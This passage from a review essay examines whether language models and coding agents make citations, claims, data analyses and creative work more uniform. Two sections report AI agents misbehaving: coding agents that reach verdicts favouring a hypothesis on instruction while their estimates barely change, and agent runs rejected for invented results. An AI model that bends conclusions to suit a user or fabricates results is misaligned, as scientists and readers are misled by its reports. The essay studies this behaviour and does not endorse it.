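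Until such training works, the variety of ideas depends largely on who prompts the model and what they ask for. *IdeaTaste* used a program to give its agents different topics. Scientists have no such coordinator, but their different specialisms can serve the same purpose if they include them in their prompts.

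## Controlled tests: which papers do models put forward?

Scientists who never ask a language model for ideas may still ask it what to read, and what they read shapes their ideas. If models recommend the same papers to everyone in a field, the range of research in that field could narrow.

### The same papers from eleven models

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell why a model recommends a paper. The paper may be famous, its authors may work at a well-known laboratory, or a search engine may have ranked it first. To remove these influences, Alemohammad and colleagues took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the years and hid the journals and citation counts. For each of 120 requests, they drew 30 of the papers at random and had a model write a short review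 or position piece citing at most ten of them. They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The researchers compared each model with a computer that picked the same number of papers at random from the same 30. Even under random choice, some papers get more citations than others by luck. When about 1,200 citations are shared among 120 papers, the twelve most cited papers, or top tenth, receive 15.6% of the citations, compared with 10% if all papers were cited equally. When the models chose, the top tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model also saw every paper about 30 times, yet left some papers entirely uncited, from 2 to 20 depending on the model. Under random choice, the chance of a given paper going uncited all 30 times is about one in 200,000.

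The limit of ten citations forced the models to choose among the papers. In trial runs without the limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. A scientist who asks a model for the five most important papers is therefore probably more exposed to its preferences than one who asks for everything relevant.

The models also tended to favour the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how much more or less often each model cited each paper than random choice would, and compared these preferences between models. The average correlation was between 0.77 and 0.83 for models from the same company, and between 0.63 and 0.70 for models from different companies. All eleven models cited the same paper in 2.5% of cases, compared with about five cases in a million if they had chosen independently.

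### Why mixing models helps so little

Using different companies' models may only partly reduce the overlap between scientists' reference lists. When Alemohammad and colleagues divided the requests equally among all eleven models, 72% of the excess overlap (the amount above random choice) remained.

A simplified version of their formula explains why. If any two models' preferences have a correlation of r, an equal mixture of L models keeps a share of the excess equal to

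r + (1 − r)/L.

Mixing models averages out the preferences peculiar to each one (the second term) but not the preferences they share. With r at 0.7 and eleven models, the formula gives 73%, close to the measured figure. With a thousand such models, it would still give 70%.

Unequal mixtures can do better. When Alemohammad and colleagues tested the best one on requests they had not used to choose it, 55% of the excess remained. But that mixture used only the three of the eleven models with the weakest preferences. With the best single model alone, 60% remained, so most of the improvement came from picking a less selective model, and variety added little.

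### Shared preference or shared good judgement?

The eleven models may have agreed because some papers are more worth citing than others. They tended to favour papers about the core methods of distillation over papers that applied it to problems such as 3D object detection. Core methods seem a sensible choice for a general review, and every request had the same broad topic, "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning". A researcher who asked about object detection might well have received the neglected papers, but the experiment can't show whether this is so because it didn't vary the topic.

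The models might also have recognised well-cited papers despite the disguise. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had models rewrite all the titles and abstracts, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini. Its preferences hardly changed. For the four rewrites that best changed the wording while keeping the meaning, the correlations between its old and new preferences were 0.96 to 1.00. It was therefore responding to what the abstracts meant, though it may still have recognised a paper from its content. About 5% of the variation in its preferences had nothing to do with good judgement, because it came from the invented authors and years, mostly from surnames assigned at random.

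To find out whether people share the models' preference, Alemohammad and colleagues gave the task to eight researchers who knew the distillation literature. The researchers completed 53 of the 120 requests. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations. Random choice would have given 18.7% (chance concentrates citations more when there are fewer of them), and the models' figures on the same requests were 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts agreed with the leading models no more often than chance would predict. They had only selected papers, while the models had also written reviews, but the models' preferences persisted when they only selected papers too.

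The experts' results are weaker evidence than they look because they largely describe one person, who completed 41 of the 53 requests. That person saw each paper about ten times and still showed no detectable favourites, whereas a reader with firm views about quality would probably choose some papers repeatedly. The expert may have thought the papers were about equally good, judged each one against the others on the list, or grown tired of reading abstracts. If the expert was tired, the result is a poor benchmark for human judgement. The study shows that the models share a preference that these experts did not, but it doesn't show whether the models or the experts chose better papers.

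Even a sensible preference could narrow a field. If every newcomer to distillation reads the same dozen good papers, fewer people will encounter the ideas in the other 108.

### When model-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the exercise for eleven more rounds, adding the models' 120 new papers to the pool each time. They used eight models from OpenAI and Google, and left out Anthropic's because they kept exceeding the citation limit. By the end, model-written papers outnumbered the real ones eleven to one.

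The models became more likely to cite real papers when they were shown them. The rate rose from 33% at the start to an average of 63%, and to 92% for the model with the strongest preference. Random choice would have kept it near 32%. But real papers became so rare that their share of all citations still fell from 100% to about 16%.

This rise can occur even if the models' preference for real papers stays the same. A model that strongly prefers real papers but has room to cite only ten can't cite them all when it sees fifteen, but it can cite both when it sees two. Comparisons within a single round support this explanation, because the models cited the same real paper more often when it happened to appear alongside fewer other real papers. Rarity may not explain the whole rise, since the models also cited later generations of model-written papers less often than the first.

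The models agreed much less about the model-written papers (a correlation of 0.20 between models) than about the real ones (0.68). This is mildly reassuring about the feedback loop in the sixth claim, but the experiment left out an important part of it, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later list. A search engine that ranks papers by citations would show highly cited papers to more readers.

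### Papers that models recall from memory

Models that recommend papers from memory are also biased towards papers that are already famous. This could add to the Matthew effect, in which well-known work attracts still more attention. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of each of 10,000 papers from many fields, and asked it for as many references as the paper had. They could match only about 43% of its suggestions to real publications. About 90% of those publications were among the most cited 10% in their field and year. Over 60% were among the most cited 1%, more than twice the share for the papers' actual references.

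Part of this tilt probably arises because a famous title appears in the training text thousands of times and an obscure one perhaps twice, so the model may reproduce the first correctly and garble the second. But the tilt remained when Algaba and colleagues compared the real references GPT-4o suggested with an equal number of each paper's most cited references. The cause makes little difference to a scientist looking for something to read, who can only read the references that exist.

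Newer models have the same bias toward highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias, since people also tend to cite well-known papers. The two models that invented the most references had the weakest bias, so models that invent fewer references will not necessarily recommend a wider range of papers.

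Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models' choices with people's more closely. They removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps, using the title, the section heading and the sentences on either side. The models chose papers cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those the authors had chosen for the same kind of citation. The bias was larger where an author was disagreeing with earlier work or improving on it. People often cite recent, little-known papers in such cases, and some of these may have appeared too late for the models to know them.

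The models also disagreed with earlier work less often than people did, in 11% to 17% of citations compared with 19%. Where the original sentence was critical, the model's replacement was critical only 35% to 51% of the time. Scientists who learn about a field from such text may not realise that its main method has critics, which could affect how they frame a problem.

Authors often cited researchers close to them in the co-authorship network, especially to support a claim, while the models cited more distant ones. Liu and colleagues consider this a benefit, and it probably is for each scientist. But if a thousand scientists leave their own circles for the same famous papers, the community's reading becomes more alike even though each of them reads more widely.

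The models' recommendations may also favour incremental studies over disruptive ones, as they did in earlier research described in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025). However, biases related to gender, ethnicity and country were weaker than those in real reference lists.

### When models search the web

Many chatbots now search for papers instead of relying on memory, but they still miss most of the papers experts would include. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers found by research agents, which search many sources and write a report, with those cited in survey articles by specialists. The best agent in the main test found 21% of the cited papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the best result was still only 25%, and the increase came mainly from listing more papers.

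Agents that miss so many papers narrow a community's reading only if they all find the same ones. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, suggests that they don't. It put the same question three times to each of the research agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The nine reports cited 157 research papers in total. Only three papers appeared in every report, and 136 were each cited by only one company's agent.

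A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the agreement that Alemohammad and colleagues found between different companies' models. Those models all chose from the same 30 papers, while the agents had to find their own. Even two agents that would choose the same papers from a shared list will cite different ones if their searches return different papers. Switching to another company's model may therefore help a scientist much more with finding papers than with choosing among them. But the evidence on searching covers only one question, and nobody checked how much nine reports by people would have overlapped. It also doesn't show whether searching reduces the bias towards famous papers, though field evidence suggests that scientists who use language models cite more varied sources.

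### The range of claims in chatbots and web search

Scientists often read a chatbot's summary instead of the sources, so the range of claims in its answers matters too. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, compared that range with the range in web search results. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways. Software broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The team did the same with up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic.

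They measured variety with a formula that ecologists use to compare the range of species in different places:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, D is about 1.2. The web pages averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. The university's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says that GPT-5's information was at least 18.7% less varied than Google's. In fact, Google's was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's, which makes GPT-5's about 16% less varied.

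Most models fell much further short. When they answered from memory, D averaged about 940. Giving them passages from the top 20 search results raised it to about 1,600, still about half the figure for the web pages. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text, which makes their answers more predictable. If so, the models that scientists prefer for their accuracy may offer a narrower range of information. But Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models for solutions to climate change and found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range.

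Variety also increased over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so current models may have closed more of the gap. This improvement and the effects of search and model size largely disappeared when Wright and colleagues compared embeddings instead, the method used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Embeddings can miss differences in meaning. For example, a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one denying it have a similarity of 0.94.

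Search added more variety to answers about the United States than to those about many other countries, and the gains were larger where the web pages were more varied. If pages written by language models come to dominate search results, much of this benefit could disappear. For five of the eight countries the team checked, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language. This supports Feng and Liu's warning that researchers who rely on AI may miss work in other languages.

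The results apply only loosely to science. Wright and colleagues chose topics with substantial Wikipedia articles, and a specialised question about battery chemistry might give a different result. Variety also isn't always useful, since a false or irrelevant claim counts as much as a true one. The 40 web pages represent what people could have read, which may be more than they did read. If most people open only the first two or three results, a community gets less variety from web search than the comparison implies.

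## Controlled tests: do AI agents analyse data in the same way?

Some scientists now hand their whole data analysis to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. If these agents all analyse data in the same way, research methods could become less varied even when scientists choose different questions. A mistake shared by every analysis would also be hard to spot, because the matching results would seem to confirm each other.

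### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

To judge whether agents are too alike, researchers need to know how much people's analyses differ. "Many-analysts" studies measure this by giving separate teams the same data and hypothesis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All the teams had survey data from 31 countries and figures for each country's immigrant population and the net change in it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

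The teams' estimates varied widely. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. The teams also drew different conclusions: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 said these data could not test it. (Some teams drew two conclusions.) Each estimate came from a specification, which is a set of choices such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. No two of the teams' 1,261 specifications were identical, yet the choices that Breznau and colleagues could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates.

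This variety is a problem for anyone who reads only one of the 73 analyses. But a reader who compares them all can see how much the answer depends on who does the analysis, which would have stayed hidden if they had been identical.

### Varied runs that resemble one another

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, gave the same task to Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5). They ran each agent 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. The human teams averaged about 17 specifications each. Codex tried a similar number per run, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many.

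An earlier version of the study concluded that the agents had not narrowed the range of methods, because Codex matched the diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. A later version separated the variety within one run from the variety across many runs. It found that a single run explored more of the possible choices than a single human team did, but that repeated runs of the same agent were collectively less diverse than the human teams.

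Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to choose which countries to study. Each human team tries two of them, and between them the teams cover all ten. Every run of an agent tries the same four. Each run is then more thorough than any team, but no run tries the other six. Individual and collective variety diverge here, as they did in the asthma example. Alizadeh and colleagues found that this divergence persisted when they compared equal numbers of specifications, and also when they pooled the two agents.

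The earlier version gives details of the agents' choices. These are the shares of runs or human teams that made each one:

| Choice | Claude Code | Codex | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the 13 countries from a well-known earlier study | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Used all available countries | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Used a multilevel method that groups people by country and year | 5% | 0% | 25% |
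| Planned to repeat the analysis leaving out one country at a time | 90% | 25% | 0% |

The agents narrowed the choice of countries but planned more checks. The last row probably exaggerates the difference, because the agents wrote full planning documents while the human teams' plans came from entries in a table. The agents' folder also contained the country data from the earlier study, which may have nudged them towards its 13 countries. The human teams knew that study too, since their first task was to reproduce its results.

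Alizadeh and colleagues also measured how similar pairs of specifications were, dividing the number of choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median similarity was 0.70 between two Codex specifications, and about 0.45 between two from Claude Code or two from people. The median was 0.55 between a Claude Code specification and a Codex one, higher than between either agent's specifications and people's (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

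The agents did differ on some important choices. Claude Code usually included both the stock and flow of immigrants in its main specification, while Codex tested them separately. Alizadeh and colleagues say human researchers did not combine the two measures, but Breznau and colleagues mention several teams that ran extra specifications with both.

The agents' estimates fell within the range of human estimates and varied no more than those did. A reader who looked only at the estimates would therefore have little reason to suspect that the agents had used a narrower range of methods.

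### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish an agent's final verdict on what its estimates mean from the design choices that produce them, because an instruction can change one without changing the other. They ran each agent another 20 times, asking it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts favoured the hypothesis in 90% of these runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's favourable verdicts rose only from three runs to five.

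Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Code reached favourable verdicts by avoiding rules for what would count as support. It set such a rule in advance in only 8 of the 20 plans, compared with 11 under the ordinary instructions. But this can't be the main explanation, because by their figures at least six of those eight runs still supported the hypothesis, whereas none of the 11 did. Claude Code may simply have been following its instruction, which asked for favourable results.

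No human team received such an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted it. People do interpret the same numbers differently. In the original study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Varied methods therefore offer limited protection against uniform conclusions if an agent reaches the conclusion its user wants. If most economists in a field expect immigration to weaken support for social policies, and word their requests accordingly, an agent could give them all the same conclusion from quite different analyses. If their expectations differ, the agent would preserve their disagreement, but that disagreement would reflect what they expected rather than what the data show.

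### Do other experiments agree?

Other studies confirm that agents do not settle on a single analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and those on television news differed even on the direction of the effect. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise reports that two AI agents given the same task and data could reach different conclusions.

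Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. When told to search aggressively for support, agents favoured the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than when told that it was implausible. The reported p-values (the usual measure of statistical significance) also shifted for two of the three datasets. Unlike in the immigration study, the instructions seem to have changed the analyses as well as the verdicts. The auditor caught many of these runs, but the effect remained.

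Agents can disagree with one another without covering the range of methods people would use, and Bertran and colleagues left open whether they cover it. To explore this question, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, mapped the decisions in 204 of the football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 19 by human teams. Adding the human analyses changed the map only modestly, which they consider a promising sign that people and agents face much the same decisions. However, 19 analyses could hardly have made a large difference to a map based on 204, and people and agents may face the same decisions but make them differently.

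In direct comparisons, human analysts' results have usually varied more than AI agents'. In a paper by Serafin Grundl, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), agents and economists obtained similar median estimates, but the economists produced more extreme ones. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) also reports that human analysts' conclusions varied more than agents'. Losing extreme estimates could be an improvement if they were mistakes. AI reviewers in Grundl's study ranked the agents' work above the economists', but they may have shared the agents' biases.

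The clearest example of AI agents omitting a method that people use comes from finance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American share fund, following the design of an earlier experiment with 164 human teams. The agents disagreed considerably. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Yet all 150 estimated changes over time by fitting a trend line, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen.

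Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have favoured a trend line. In a second experiment, reported in *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) gave AI systems the same instructions that the 164 human teams had received. According to Gao and Xiao, those systems also concentrated on a narrow set of methods, which makes the wording of Gao and Xiao's instructions a less likely explanation for the narrowing in general.

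Using several models would have revealed a wider range of methods for some choices in the finance study. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one type of statistic, while all of those running on Claude Opus used another. Gao and Xiao also tried 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A team that consulted several models would still not learn of a method that none of them used.

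### Copying good examples

Gao and Xiao's agents analysed the data much more similarly after each read the five top-rated reports. Earlier, written reviews from other AI agents had left the spread of estimates almost unchanged, even though 42% of the agents changed a measure in response. After the agents read the reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that ended up using the same type of measure. Of the agents that had used the less favoured statistic for market efficiency, 71% switched to the one in the top reports.

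Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either change. The result resembles the mathematical models in which a community copies its leaders and stops exploring. It also suggests that tests of isolated agents may understate the narrowing in real use, where agents can read well-known papers before choosing a method.

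### Can users' beliefs preserve variety?

The assumptions scientists bring to an agent might make its analyses more varied. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested this with the question about immigration and social policy. They told each agent that it held either pro-immigration or anti-immigration views, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but then diverged, and the gap widened further when the agents chose what to report.

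Alizadeh and colleagues found no such effect when they told agents to hold an anti-immigration belief, possibly because they averaged the estimates from all of a run's specifications. Miao and colleagues instead had agents use earlier results to decide what to try next and then report a single favourite, which gave a belief more opportunities to influence the answer.

Miao and colleagues calculate that the gap between their agents was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The human figure is disputed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that researchers' ideology influenced their results, but Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the association to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. After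 they corrected the error, the association was no longer statistically significant. This dispute does not affect the finding that the agents diverged, but human researchers may not diverge in the same way.

About 80% of the human specifications used methods that Miao and colleagues' agents also tried. This overlap is encouraging, though the agents had been given opposing beliefs and had tried thousands of specifications. It suggests that when something leads agents to approach a problem differently from one another, they can use most of the methods people use, much as individual topics made agents' research proposals more varied. But an analysis chosen because it suits a belief is a poor substitute for one based on a different understanding of the problem.

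### From one dataset to a whole science

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the question and the data. The experiments therefore did not directly test whether agents narrow the range of questions, and they tested only part of the choice of method. In ordinary research, a team might interview immigrants or run an experiment instead of analysing a survey, but neither the agents nor the human teams in these experiments had that option.

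Many of the fifty specifications from one agent are also small variations on one plan, such as leaving out a different country each time. They share its assumptions about what the survey measures, so the fifty aren't independent viewpoints. The 12 human conclusions that the data could not test the hypothesis came from questioning those assumptions. Alizadeh and colleagues sorted the agents' verdicts only into support or lack of support, so their comparison can't show whether any agent raised the same objection.

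Whether an agent widens or narrows the range of analyses depends on how many teams study the same question. Usually only one team analyses a dataset for a given purpose, and an agent could help that team try more approaches than it would alone. The range narrows when many teams use the same agent on one question, or perhaps when teams with different questions all accept its default method. None of these studies tested the second case, which may be more common.

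The immigration question may also be unusual. Breznau and colleagues note that researchers often have fewer decisions to make when they analyse experiments, and can have more when they analyse brain scans or telescope data. And the agents worked without a scientist who might overrule them. An epidemiologist who knows that one hospital records deaths differently can tell the agent to leave that hospital out, and a colleague elsewhere will know different things about their own data.

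## Experiments with people who write and think with a model

Similar suggestions narrow research only if people act on them, and the third claim in the chain is that they do. Usage records have no comparison group, but experimenters can create one by giving a model to only some people. They can then compare the range of work each group produces.

### Better stories, more alike

This line of research began with an experiment on fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people online to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

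Offering writers one idea raised their stories' novelty ratings by 5.4%, and offering five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored poorly on a creativity test beforehand. With five ideas on offer, their stories were rated 10.7% more novel, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

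Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one idea and by 0.72 when they were offered five. These increases are small, but they equal about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on the ideas they had read.

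Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. As with Kitcher's chemists, a choice that makes sense for each person leaves the group with less variety. But the writers earned nothing extra for a good or unusual story, and they could only request ideas from the model, not discuss them with it.

### The same toy nine times

In brainstorming experiments, Lee and Chung asked people to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household objects with ChatGPT, with a web search or unaided. ChatGPT made the average idea more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*.

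In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed ideas from five experiments, looking at them as a group. ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse than other participants' in 37 of 45 comparisons. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the unaided ideas overlapped.

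The ideas were similar partly because everyone had the same assignment and many users typed similar prompts, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* explains. Scientists working on different problems would type different prompts, so two of them would probably arrive at the same idea less often than participants in the toy experiment did.

Meincke also recommends brainstorming with five different models. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this would help much. Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, who worked separately. In one, they had to list creative uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The models' answers were about as original as people's on average, but they were more alike. Among seven models from different companies, the average semantic distance between two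 models' lists of uses was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's. On a longer set of objects, the models from different companies differed from one another hardly more than five versions of Llama did (0.445 and 0.441).

Telling the models to be bold and original raised the distance from 0.46 to 0.58, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that increasing the randomness of the models' output made them write nonsense. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may produce more varied output.

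### How large the effect is

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and without it. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. A conference paper on the same studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this means that a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random piece of unaided work about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The nine identical castles are therefore an extreme case.

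The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. A research question is more like a defined problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* likewise reports that AI made people's proposals for a circular economy, in which materials are reused, more alike. But a task can also be so narrow that people's ideas would be similar even without AI. Meincke and colleagues suspected that this explained the one brainstorming experiment without a clear fall in diversity.

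### What editing and rewards recover

In most of these experiments, people had little reason to improve on a model's first suggestion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials that gave them a reason. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of the participants could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Separately, half competed for bonuses for the most original entries, while the others could earn a bonus for technical quality.

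Most people with access to the model asked it for a complete draft, and the drafts were very similar. Many stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. People then revised the drafts heavily. As measured by embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts. The finished texts were still more alike than texts written without the model in 19 of 28 comparisons.

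In the camera trial, the reward for originality made the assisted pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding measures, although they remained less diverse than unaided writing. The effect in the story trial was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. People rewarded for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text, and their work was of slightly lower technical quality.

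This is good news for science to the extent that science rewards originality. Journals and prizes reward it, but the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed were more willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed likely to be true than ones that seemed novel. Experience with AI may not keep work varied either, since Jo and Raghavan found that people who had used it more tended to copy more of its text, which made their work less varied.

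The story writers also had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the model. Their stories still became more alike, so scientists who bring their own idea to ChatGPT may not avoid the same effect. By the end, the assisted stories shared hardly any more wording than the unaided ones, but they were still closer in structure and style when compared using embeddings. Rewriting a model's draft in one's own words may therefore make its influence harder to see without removing it.

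### Co-writing: whose style, and whose opinion?

Autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types, can influence people who never ask for an idea. *AI与人* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, describes an experiment in which Indians and Americans wrote with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made writing within each country more alike and made the Indians sound more American. Descriptions of Diwali, the festival of lights, became generic.

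This result complicates the hope that language models will bring more people whose first language is not English into science. A hydrologist in Chennai may publish more easily with a model's help but lose some of the local detail that made the work distinctive. However, the experiment measured writing about culture, so it doesn't show that using a model would change what researchers choose to study.

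A second kind of experiment is more relevant to framing. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which people wrote about social media with an assistant secretly slanted for or against social media. The writers tended to adopt the assistant's position in their text, and their opinions moved the same way in a later survey. 科技日报 reports that an effect was still present weeks later.

Economists who ask ChatGPT about rising rents may frame the problem alike, and autocomplete could have the same effect on economists who never ask a model about it. The experiment makes this plausible, but its assistant was deliberately slanted, and people's views about social media are probably easier to shift than an economist's views on housing. Scientists also have to defend their framing to colleagues and reviewers. Even if assistants do persuade their users, opinions would converge only if most people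 used assistants that lean the same way, because assistants with opposite slants would push their users apart.

### After the model is taken away

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether people regain their variety as soon as they stop using a model, which would make the narrowing easy to reverse. They had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week. Half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and everyone worked unaided on the first and last days and again a month later.

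The students with ChatGPT had more novel and useful ideas while they used it. On the seventh day, this advantage had mostly gone, but their ideas remained more alike. At the start, the average similarity of ideas was almost the same in the two groups (0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other). A month after the experiment, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other. If this result holds up, people's ideas can stay more alike after the benefit of using a model has faded.

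The results call for caution because the groups had only about 30 people each, and the paper's text contradicts one of its tables on whether the ChatGPT users' ideas were still more novel after a month. Similarity scores can also make a result look more certain than it is, because each person's ideas enter into many comparisons and one unusual student can shift dozens of scores at once. Ordinary significance tests do not account for this, so Jo and Raghavan adjusted for it.

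*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a larger study by Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, offers some support from two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In the first, people thought of unusual uses for three objects. Some saw ideas from GPT-4o, some saw strategies it suggested for having ideas, and a control group saw neither. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone did the task unaided with a new object. Those who had seen GPT-4o's ideas or strategies were no more original than the control group, and in some cases less original and less varied. The similarity between people's ideas persisted more among those who had seen strategies, perhaps because a general recipe is easier to reuse on a new object than a specific idea.

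But the break was only a minute of Snake, so the study can't show whether the effect would last a week. When de Rooij and Biskjaer combined the few available studies, they also found signs that the effect persists, but Dolan reports that this conclusion is tentative.

### Do people lose the skill?

Whether using a model makes people less able is a separate question from whether it makes them more alike. When the students in Liu and colleagues' experiment lost access to ChatGPT, they returned to about the same level as the control group, so five days with the model seem neither to have damaged their creativity nor to have taught them much.

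Kumar and colleagues found a clearer loss in their second experiment. People had to find a word that connects three others, a task with a correct answer. They scored higher while they had the model's help. But those who had received guidance rather than answers later did worse on their own than people who had never had help. This is surprising because teachers usually expect students to learn more from guidance than from answers. The guidance may have interfered with methods that people already had, but the test came too soon to show whether they would have recovered.

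People still learning a field could be more vulnerable. In the fiction experiment, the least creative writers gained the most from AI, so beginners may have the strongest reason to rely on it. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that models harm creativity most when people use them early in the search for ideas. They also cite a study in which people who wrote with a model remembered less of their text and felt less ownership of it than people who wrote alone or with a search engine.

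A doctoral student who asks a model for every research question might get better questions at first but never learn to find their own. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) propose, as a theory to test, that continued use of a model could weaken a person's ability to generate ideas. Experiments that last a minute or a month are too short to show what happens over a five-year doctorate.

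### When a model makes a group more varied

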